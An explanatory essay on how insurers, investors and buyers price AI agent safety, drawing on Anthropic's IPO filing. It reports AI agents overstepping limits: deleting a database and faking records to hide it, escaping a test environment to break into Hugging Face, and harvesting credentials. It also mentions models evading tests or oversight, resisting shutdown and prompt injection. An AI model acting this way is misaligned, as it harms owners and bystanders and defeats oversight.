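# How markets and buyers price the safety of AI systems: disclosure, procurement and liability

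## What it means to price the safety of an AI system

Pricing the safety of an AI agent means estimating in advance how much money its mistakes will lose and settling who will bear those losses. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running software or moving money, with little or no human approval. Companies now buy agents to answer customers, write code and pay bills, and the agents' mistakes sometimes cost somebody money. The losses may fall on the developer that trains the underlying model, the vendor that sells a product built on it, the deployer that uses the product, an insurer, or third parties who had no dealings with any of them.

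Two older practices might guide how AI safety is priced. Manufacturers price in defects. A small share of kettles will fail, so the price of every kettle includes the cost of refunds and lawsuits. Companies treat computer security more like a running cost, because attackers keep changing their methods. AI agents may not fit either pattern, and whether they do affects how much autonomy a vendor can afford to sell.

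### Where safety shows up as money

Vendors rarely list safety as a separate charge. A buyer who distrusts an AI agent offers less for it or doesn't buy it. A vendor that promises in the contract to repay losses its agent causes gives the buyer something valuable, even if the list price stays the same.

An insurance premium is the closest thing to an explicit price for an AI system's safety. In Expansión's *Ya existen pólizas de seguro para las alucinaciones de la IA* (2026), a strategist at Harbor, which sells cover for AI agents in Mexico, puts the annual premium at 1% to 5% of the sum insured. Cover of 100 million pesos would cost between one and five million a year, depending on what the agent does, how much it acts without supervision and what controls the company has. These figures come from one seller, not a market survey, but they show that this seller's premium for the same amount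 of cover can vary fivefold with risk.

Safety also affects the cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding a company. This effect is hard to observe from outside. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, the AI developer Anthropic's share offering was reportedly six times oversubscribed, even though its offering documents described models getting around network restrictions. Heavy demand at the offered price doesn't show whether investors would have paid more for a safer company.

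The price of safety also includes what the developer spends on tests and monitoring, and the revenue it gives up while a release is delayed. At the extreme, a government refuses permission to sell, and the price of insufficient safety is all the revenue the seller loses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes wider releases of the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI as barred or delayed, partly on national security grounds. The paper also argues for more insurance, in which its authors may have a commercial interest: the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, and many co-authors come from insurers and AI developers.

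Adding these sums together would be misleading because a change in one can change another. A developer that spends more on testing may pay a lower insurance premium, and a vendor that accepts more liability will probably raise its purchase price to compensate.

### Expected losses and rare ones

Any of these prices starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of each loss times its size, summed over a year. Trout and colleagues break it into severity, probability per unit of use, and exposure, which is how much the company uses the agent. An error that costs $200 and occurs once in a thousand tasks has an expected cost of 20 cents a task, or $10,000 a year at 50,000 tasks a year.

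A tail loss is a rare loss far larger than the usual ones. It can bankrupt a company even if it adds little to the expected loss, so the expected loss alone is a poor basis for a price. An insurer that covers tail losses has to hold capital in reserve, commonly enough to withstand a once-in-200-years loss, and the investors who supply that capital want a return on it. The insurer therefore adds a risk loading to the expected loss to pay for that return and to cover its own uncertainty about the estimate. As a result, two risks with the same expected loss can have quite different premiums. If the tail is heavy enough, a single claim can exceed the premiums from all other customers combined, and signing up more customers makes the insurer's position worse.

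All of this covers only losses that fall on a party to the sale. Losses that fall on anyone else are external harm, and they affect the price only if something, usually the law, makes a party to the sale pay for them.

### Three ways the price goes wrong

**Buyers cannot see quality.** Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”*, traces the problem to the horse trader's question: "if he wants to sell that horse, do I really want to buy it?" His original paper, Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, applies it to used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose that car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth less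 than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and average quality drops to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so nobody trades.

A vendor that spends heavily to make its agent safer faces the same problem as someone selling a good used car. If buyers cannot verify that the agent is safer than others, they pay for average safety and the vendor cannot recover the money it spent.

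The analogy is limited because a car's owner knows its faults, while a developer knows its own test results and incident records but may still be surprised by a rare failure. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's concession that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior." Akerlof shows that when both sides have the same estimate of quality, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects the expected quality. The lemons argument therefore applies to what developers know and withhold, but not to what nobody knows. AI buyers are also worse off than car buyers in one respect, because car buyers soon find out what they bought. An agent with a 1% chance of severe failure each year has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without one, and its owner will have learned very little about its safety in that time.

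*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when some are lemons, or low-quality products. Participants worked through three tasks over ten rounds, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten systems. With no information about the systems, people used them too little when lemons were scarce and too much when lemons were common. In the classic account of a lemons market, wary buyers leave, but these participants kept using the systems and did worse as a result. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even when participants could see both scores, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Accuracy and data quality are easier to score than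 the chance of a rare disaster, so real buyers of safety probably face a harder problem.

Insurers are in the same position as buyers. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give financial advice, one with output filters and human oversight and one without. If an insurer charges both companies the same rate, the careful one is overcharged and may decline cover, leaving the insurer with the careless one, a problem known as adverse selection.

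**Insured parties take less care.** *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) defines this problem, known as moral hazard, as the weaker incentive to take care once the risk has passed to an insurer. For example, a retailer's refund agent might pay out $100,000 a year that it should have refused. A weekly review would cost $30,000 a year and halve the loss, so an uninsured retailer would save $20,000 a year by paying for it. If the retailer has a policy that repays every bad refund at a flat premium, the review still costs $30,000 but saves the retailer nothing.

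Insurers know this and leave part of each loss with the customer. In this case a 20% share would be too small, because the review would then save the retailer only $10,000. The share would have to exceed 60%. A premium discount of $30,000 to $50,000 for companies that do the review would suit both sides better. Trout also lists monitoring, conditions on cover and refusal to pay when the customer breaks the terms. He argues that insurance can reduce harm overall where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The effect of insurance on safety therefore depends on how well the insurer carries them out.

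**Outsiders have no say in what safety measures a company buys.** Suppose that a monitoring tool costs $40,000 a year and prevents expected losses of $10,000 to the company running an agent and $90,000 to outsiders. The tool prevents more loss than it costs, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. Liability law can make the company bear the $90,000, provided that a court holds it responsible and it has the money. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has less financial reason to prevent that harm.

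Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) recounts how agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Because Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander to the test, it could not respond by taking its business elsewhere, as a dissatisfied customer could. Trout argues that markets discipline companies least for accidents of this type, where the injured party is outside the product sale.

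### Accident, misuse and unauthorised action

How well a price can work also depends on the kind of failure. In an accident, the system fails at the job it was meant to do. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and costs, according to Expansión. Of the three kinds of failure, accidents are the closest to product defects. Such errors recur, so a company can count them, and each usually costs a modest amount. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, which found that errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable for insurers.

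Misuse is different because the system does what a customer asks and the customer intends harm, for example by using a capable model to find weaknesses in other people's software. The past frequency of misuse is a poor guide to future risk because the offender chooses the time and target and can adapt to defences. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and they note that some scholars have found that ransomware insurance made ransomware attacks more profitable.

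In the remaining case, the system pursues its task in ways that nobody authorised. A coding agent from the software company Replit had instructions to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and then created about 4,000 false records that hid the damage. The break-in at Hugging Face is another example. Older insurance policies may not cover such incidents, because there is no criminal to pursue and perhaps no careless employee either. Stewarts point out that cover for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator. Insurers have started to address the problem explicitly in newer policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one from the insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval.

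The boundaries are not always clear. An outsider can make an agent act against its owner's interests by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. This is an attack, as in ordinary computer security, but it works only because the agent has permission to act.

### An invented example: 200,000 invoices

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year and wants an AI agent to pay them. Handling an invoice costs $6 when a person does it and $0.50 when the agent does. The agent makes an ordinary error, such as paying the wrong amount, once in every 10,000 invoices, and each error costs $5,000. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a severe failure that costs $10 million.

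| | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| People pay the invoices | 200,000 × $6 | $1,200,000 |
| The agent pays them | 200,000 × $0.50 | $100,000 |
| Gross saving | | $1,100,000 |
| Expected cost of ordinary errors | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a severe failure | 1% × $10 million | $100,000 |
| Saving after expected losses | | $900,000 |

The example assumes that people make no errors, which makes the agent look worse than it should. Clerks also mistype account numbers and fall for forged invoices, so a real comparison would credit the agent for the human mistakes it avoids.

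The two expected losses are equal, but the loss from severe failures varies far more from year to year. If errors occur independently, the yearly cost of the ordinary ones has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about $22,000 around its average of $100,000, which the company can budget for. The standard deviation for the severe failure is about $1 million. In most years the agent saves the company roughly $1 million, but in a year with a severe failure the company ends up about $9 million worse off, which cancels the savings from nine good years.

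The $10 million loss could come from any of the three kinds of harm: a fault that makes the agent pay every supplier twice, an employee who directs the agent to pay a shell company, or an agent that bypasses an approval step to clear a backlog. The 1% is the least certain number in the table, and ten years without a severe failure would hardly distinguish it from 0.2%. At 0.2% the expected cost of a severe failure would be $20,000, at 5% it would be $500,000, and at 10% it would cancel the whole saving.

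### Who decides what, and in what order

The buyer first decides whether the job is worth automating, and on these figures it is. The buyer then checks who measured the error rates and on what invoices. Next, the buyer negotiates the contract, including a liability cap that limits how much of a loss the vendor must repay. The buyer needs those terms to know what loss it still carries and to choose between insuring it at the premium offered and keeping it. The buyer sets the level of autonomy last, and must then revisit the earlier decisions, because having a person approve large payments costs money and changes the odds of both kinds of failure.

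An insurer first decides whether to cover this kind of loss. If so, it estimates how often the loss will occur and how large it could get, and checks whether one fault could hit many customers in the same week. It then sets the premium loading, a limit on what it will pay, and the controls the customer must keep in place.

A regulator's decision may come before any of these, because a buyer cannot use an agent that the vendor is not allowed to sell. The regulator has to ask whether the remaining danger is acceptable, under what conditions, and to whom. It also has to count all the harm to outsiders, including the part that the companies involved will never pay for through contracts, lawsuits or insurance.

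## What developers tell investors, and how investors price it

When investors value an AI developer, they also price, at least in principle, the harm its systems might do. In the United States, they start with the prospectus, which a company must give buyers when it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The prospectus describes the company's business, accounts and risks. It is part of a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

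### The law on risk factors

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors, known as risk factors, that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company has to explain how each risk could affect it, and the SEC discourages warnings so general that any company could give them. Since 2020, a risk factor section longer than 15 pages has also needed a summary of no more than two pages, a rule the SEC hoped would encourage companies to write less.

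The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, the two components of an expected loss, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material. But the company doesn't have to state either number, and harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it could hurt the company through lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation.

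The threat of lawsuits explains much of the length of the risk warnings, because an extra warning adds only a few lines and could prevent a large claim. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or misled them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was careless. Their damages are the difference between the offering price and the shares' value when they sue. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 in November 2026. If an undisclosed problem took the price to $60, claims could reach about $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause.

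The same threat discourages developers from publishing probabilities. Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts in 1995 but excluded IPOs from it. Courts do protect forecasts that come with specific warnings, which gives developers a reason to add more warnings. Publishing a number is riskier, because under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. A developer that wrote "1% a year" would give plaintiffs a reason to look for higher internal estimates, and some exist. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%. The word "could" in a prospectus is consistent with his estimate and with anyone else's.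 Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the style before any text was public, with mock risk factors that begin with "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

However, the law limits how vague a company can be. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing data breaches as a possible risk when it already knew that a flaw had exposed users' data. A company that has had incidents therefore has good reason to describe them.

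### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC. Reuters reviewed a version in September in which risk factors filled roughly 80 of 261 pages. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing's cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff can ask a company to explain or add to its filing, but they don't test its models.

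As Wang and Soni note, few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that AI systems with less human oversight could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic adds that a serious incident at any other developer could also hurt its business through public backlash and new regulation. It also warns that models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic presents this as a concern about future systems and does not claim that its Claude models behave this way now.

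In the September draft, Anthropic also conceded that models may notice when it is testing them, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than after release, so anyone who sets a price from test results could underestimate the risk.

Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. Losses that insurers don't cover fall on shareholders until the company's money runs out, and then on the victims.

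Anthropic's filing is far more exact about its computing commitments than about the risks of AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended version of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and a commitment of about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. The warnings that journalists have quoted include no probability of failure or range of losses. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in the September draft, although Anthropic had said earlier that month that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one sample week. In the same draft, Anthropic told investors that returns on its safety spending are uncertain and that it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy systems.

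SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Its risk factors took up about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. Quantinuum's section is more than three times as long as Meta's, although few people fear that a quantum computer will escape its owner's control. Much of the length probably reflects how lawyers now write.

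Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, then offered more shares at a higher price of $83 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on its existing shares. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

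### Reading a safety report beside a prospectus

Developers publish most of their safety evidence outside their investor disclosures, in documents such as the system card that accompanies a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to release a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

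These laws cover a different kind of harm from the one that worries most buyers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical company with 200,000 invoices feared a $10 million failure, a hundredth of that sum. Its AI developer could comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about such a failure.

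The penalties differ as well. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer with tens of billions of dollars at stake under Section 11 will probably take more care over what it tells investors.

Statements in these documents are more informative when some observation could show them to be false, and by that standard the most informative passage in Anthropic's filing may be the account of its cyber evaluations. *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, in IBTimes UK, reports that four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because an evaluation partner's configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.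 One early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no sign of the models coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight. The affected parties and the partner could confirm or dispute much of this account.

Safety reports contain more judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an outside review by the evaluation group METR alongside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses similar terms for its conclusions, such as "unlikely" and "low", and lists reasons why they might be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.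 The "low" in the risk report is consistent with the "could" in the prospectus, since either word could describe a chance of 0.1% or 3%.

The table applies the test to six statements. One is a promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Another is a warning from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

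| Statement | Kind | What an investor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Four models entered outside systems (prospectus, via IBTimes UK) | Past event | Ask the affected parties and the evaluation partner |
| Monitoring does not cover every deployment (prospectus, via IBTimes UK) | Present fact | Ask what share it covers and which customers fall outside it |
| Safeguards may prove inadequate (prospectus, via NDTV Profit) | Warning | Nothing, since no outcome could disprove it |
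| Expected harm from known misalignment is low (Anthropic, August) | Opinion | Ask what "low" means in deaths or dollars |
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Anthropic, August) | Opinion with evidence | Have a specialist read the tests behind it |
| Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" over safety (Hindustan Times) | Intention | Compare later release dates with the test results |

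Investors can learn more by comparing two documents than by reading either alone. Anthropic's safety policy requires extra safeguards once AI greatly speeds up AI research. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic reported in August that its models did not meet the policy's definition of this threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Rijo found that the November amendment added a statement to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. This change came in less than three months and is relevant to costs and release dates. However, Anthropic also revised the threshold in the August report, so the two documents may use different definitions.

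The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares the financial disclosures in a company's confidential drafts with those in its public filing. Anthropic's table of contractual obligations, for example, stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing. Some changes between drafts follow questions from SEC staff, but others reflect new business or a change of mind, and an outsider can't always tell which.

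Investors have no access to part of the record. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it exempts those reports from public-records requests. Anthropic's definition of such an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Anthropic says in the prospectus that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with systems that oversee them. Investors can't look up whether any of those cases led to a report.

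### Whether the warnings inform investors

Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in IPO history. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, while thezvi compares it with what AI researchers say elsewhere.

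The argument that such warnings only protect the issuer rests on the issuer's incentives. The State of AI points out that frank language would give plaintiffs a signed admission, while the company's own staff would publicly contradict an understatement. A long list of things that "could" happen avoids both problems. Evidence from ordinary companies partly supports this view. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that markets reacted less to new risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it.

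Other research found that risk-factor sections are informative. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk disclose more of it and that investors take the disclosures into account. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) counted specific details such as names, places and amounts, and found that markets reacted more strongly to filings with more of them. None of these studies covers a risk that has never occurred, so they are only a rough guide to extinction warnings. They still suggest that the specific details in Anthropic's filing deserve more attention than the rest.

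Liability law probably produces both the useful parts of what developers tell investors, such as accounts of known incidents, and the useless parts. Voluntary reports, where less money is at stake, can go further. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he was at first sceptical of these reports, but the August edition revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His assessment assumes that Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst.

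Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said the more immediate issue for investors is how "model misbehavior" affects whether the company can scale. If he is right, safety should have some detectable effect on prices.

### Looking for safety in a share price

Economists look for the effect of news on a share with an event study. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, typically from 100 to 250 trading days before the news. They then calculate:

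abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how much the share price usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. The part in brackets is the share's expected return based only on the market's movement.

Alphabet's shares fell about 7.7% on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot turned out to contain a factual error about a space telescope. The US market fell about 1.1% that day. With an assumed β of 1.1 and α of zero, the predicted return was −1.2% and the abnormal return −6.5%, or roughly $90 billion of market value. The error alone can't explain a loss that large. Microsoft had announced an AI version of its search engine the day before, and investors were probably rethinking Google's lead in search. The formula removes the market's movement but not the effects of other events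 at the company that week.

Anthropic's debut doesn't qualify as an event study. The 17% first-day gain is a raw return. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows at the time, so an adjusted figure might be higher, but a share with no trading history has no β to adjust with. The $83 starting price is also the wrong baseline, because the company and its banks chose it. US offerings since 1980 have gained a little under 19% on average on their first day, according to figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, so Anthropic's gain was ordinary. The extinction warnings had also been in the news since September, so investors had weeks to take them into account before the first trade.

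*Litigation Risk and IPO Underpricing* (Lowry and Shu, 2002) argues that companies likely to face lawsuits set a lower offer price as a form of insurance, since buyers can't claim Section 11 damages while the shares trade above it. Anthropic's offer price was $83 and its first close was $97.17, so the shares would have to fall nearly 15% from that close before damages began. The gap comes to about $13.9 billion across the shares sold. Some of that may be insurance against future lawsuits, including safety lawsuits, but most IPOs show a similar gap without AI safety risk to explain it.

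Once Anthropic has traded for a year or so, researchers could properly study how an incident affects its share price, but only if the effect is large. If the shares' abnormal return usually varies by about 3% a day, an incident would have to move them by about 6% to stand out, which is $66 billion on a value of $1.1 trillion. The invoice company's $10 million failure, even if Anthropic paid for all of it, would come to about a thousandth of 1% of that value. Analysts' valuations differ by much more than 6%. Morningstar put the fair value at $92 a share, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, which is worth about $128 today at an assumed 10% annual return. With a gap that wide, a safety discount of several per cent could go unnoticed.

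The effect of revenue news is easier to detect. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known before the listing, thezvi interpreted prediction markets as lowering the company's valuation by about 4%. That too was a raw change, but its cause was fairly clear. To test Anthropic's belief that the market will reward safety, researchers would have to compare many developers with independently measured safety records, but only a handful of frontier developers have public shares.

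### What a bond yield contains

Bonds look more promising, because a lender gains nothing from spectacular growth and cares mainly about repayment. Suppose that a safe government bond yields r for one year and a company's bond yields y. The company defaults with probability p, and in a default lenders lose a share L of what it promised them. For each dollar lent, the average repayment is (1 + y) × (1 − pL). Lenders who care only about averages will want this to equal 1 + r, which gives:

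y − r = pL × (1 + y), or roughly: spread = probability of default × share lost

thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds carry a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt "seems to be trading around 8.5%". Junior lenders stand behind others in a bankruptcy. These figures are one commentator's account, without confirmation from Anthropic or a rating agency, so the calculation is only an illustration. With an assumed government yield of 4.5%, the spread is 4 percentage points. If junior lenders would lose 80% in a default, the implied probability is 4% ÷ 80%, or 5% a year (4.6% with the exact formula).

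That is probably too high. Companies rated BB+ have historically defaulted at well under 1% a year. Lenders charge more than the average loss because they also want compensation for bearing uncertainty, much like the loading in an insurance premium, and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. Junior debt is also riskier than a company's main rating may imply.

The risk of a safety disaster accounts for part of that 5%, but the yield doesn't show how much. A lender who sees a 0.1% chance of default from a safety disaster and 4.9% from everything else will pay the same price as one who sees 2% and 3%. Default from other causes is plausible, since Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The two kinds of cause also overlap, because a regulator might delay a model after an incident, leaving the company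 without enough revenue to pay for its computers. It isn't obvious whether to attribute that default to safety or to something else.

A researcher could compare how the spread changes after an incident with spreads at similar companies, but Anthropic's bonds might hardly move. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) puts the company's debt at $6.2 billion, and The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the IPO. Anthropic could lose a $10 billion lawsuit and still repay its lenders many times over. A steady bond price after an accident would therefore mean only that lenders still expected repayment.

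### An outcome in which nobody collects

None of these comparisons captures the worst risk in the prospectus, human extinction. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically". Suppose that a share would be worth $150 today and a bond $100 if extinction were impossible. A 10% chance that everyone dies before either pays would reduce those values to $135 and $90. Both fall by the same proportion, so the share is still worth one and a half times as much as the bond. The risk also cancels out of the spread between Anthropic's bonds and government bonds, because government bonds would go unpaid too.

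A disaster that ruins an AI developer but leaves its investors alive hits the developer's shares first, then its junior debt, and barely affects government bonds.

Extinction risk does change the value of all future money compared with money today, and that comparison is what an interest rate expresses. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, build an argument on this point. In the standard model of saving, the interest rate after inflation is roughly:

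real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × growth in consumption)

The last term is there because people who expect to be much richer later see less reason to save now, and γ measures the strength of that effect. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and γ of 1, the real rate is 3%. If savers came to share Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade, about 1.05% a year, the real rate would rise to about 4%. If they expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year and no extinction, it would rise to 11%. Because either belief would raise long-term rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates of the time that markets did not expect AI to transform or end the world soon. They also showed that, across countries, higher expected growth has been associated with higher real rates.

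The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people act on their beliefs. Someone who expects the world to end could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks limit how much they lend. A trader could bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If few people with money hold the belief, or those who hold it don't change how they save, rates will hardly move. A low rate is then better evidence of what most savers do than of how great the danger is.

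AI might also lower interest rates if people save more, either because they fear for their jobs or because they want to own shares in whatever the machines produce. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran an event study on US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell on average after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Using the standard model, they interpret this as investors expecting less growth or thinking extreme outcomes, good or bad, are less likely. The result is suggestive at best, because there were few releases and other economic news came out in the same weeks, but it counts against the idea that each new model has frightened bond investors.

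A rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret. The Korea Times reports that borrowing costs were rising when Anthropic listed. That fits growing fear of extinction and growing hope of an economic boom, but also the simpler explanation that AI companies and governments were borrowing heavily.

Even a clear extinction premium in interest rates would do little to make AI developers careful, because every borrower would pay it. A family with a mortgage would pay the same extra percentage point as an AI developer, regardless of who creates the risk.

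## What buyers ask for before they sign

Unlike an interest rate, a customer can single out a careless developer by asking for evidence of safety and refusing to sign without it. Buyers are also better placed than investors to judge the risk, because they know what the agent will do in their business and roughly what its mistakes would cost.

### Start with the use, not the product

The same model can summarise meeting notes or pay suppliers, so a buyer should classify each use by the harm it could do. The main questions are what the agent can change, how much it could lose before anyone noticed, whether someone could reverse the loss, and whether outsiders would suffer. A poor summary does little harm and a colleague can correct it, but money sent to a fraudulent account may be gone within hours.

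A good risk classification states how much money is at risk and who can stop the system. The hypothetical company with 200,000 invoices a year might write that its agent could pay out $10 million before the next bank reconciliation, and that the treasurer can suspend its access. A poor classification is just a label such as "medium risk", or applies one rating to every department that buys the product. The classification then determines how much checking is worth paying for, since a tool that takes meeting notes doesn't need a month of tests.

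### Ask the vendor for evidence

Next, the buyer asks for test results on the product it will use, with the same model version, connected tools and permissions. A developer's system card isn't enough, because it describes the underlying model, and the instructions, tools and data access the vendor adds can cause other failures. 3L3C's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a blog post about customer service agents, suggests asking how often the vendor tests, whether the tests cover actions or only chat, and what happens after a failure.

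A vendor has clearly tested its system if it reports 14 wrong payments in 100,000 test invoices, says that most were duplicates, and explains what it changed afterwards. Reporting no failures probably means the vendor tested too little. A single accuracy figure is also a poor answer, even if it sounds high. At "99% accurate", the invoice company would have 2,000 errors a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost $10 million, as much as the severe failure the company fears.

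### Test it on the buyer's own cases

Good general results don't guarantee that an agent suits a particular job. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners then had to adjust the service.

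The same court order describes a more careful buyer, the Pentagon. Before it approves a new Claude model for operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work.

The invoice company can do something similar with old invoices whose correct payment it knows. It should add some traps, such as forged invoices, changed bank details and emails with hidden instructions, because ordinary records contain few of them. It should score the traps separately, because the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the failure rate on ordinary work.

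### Set the pass mark in advance

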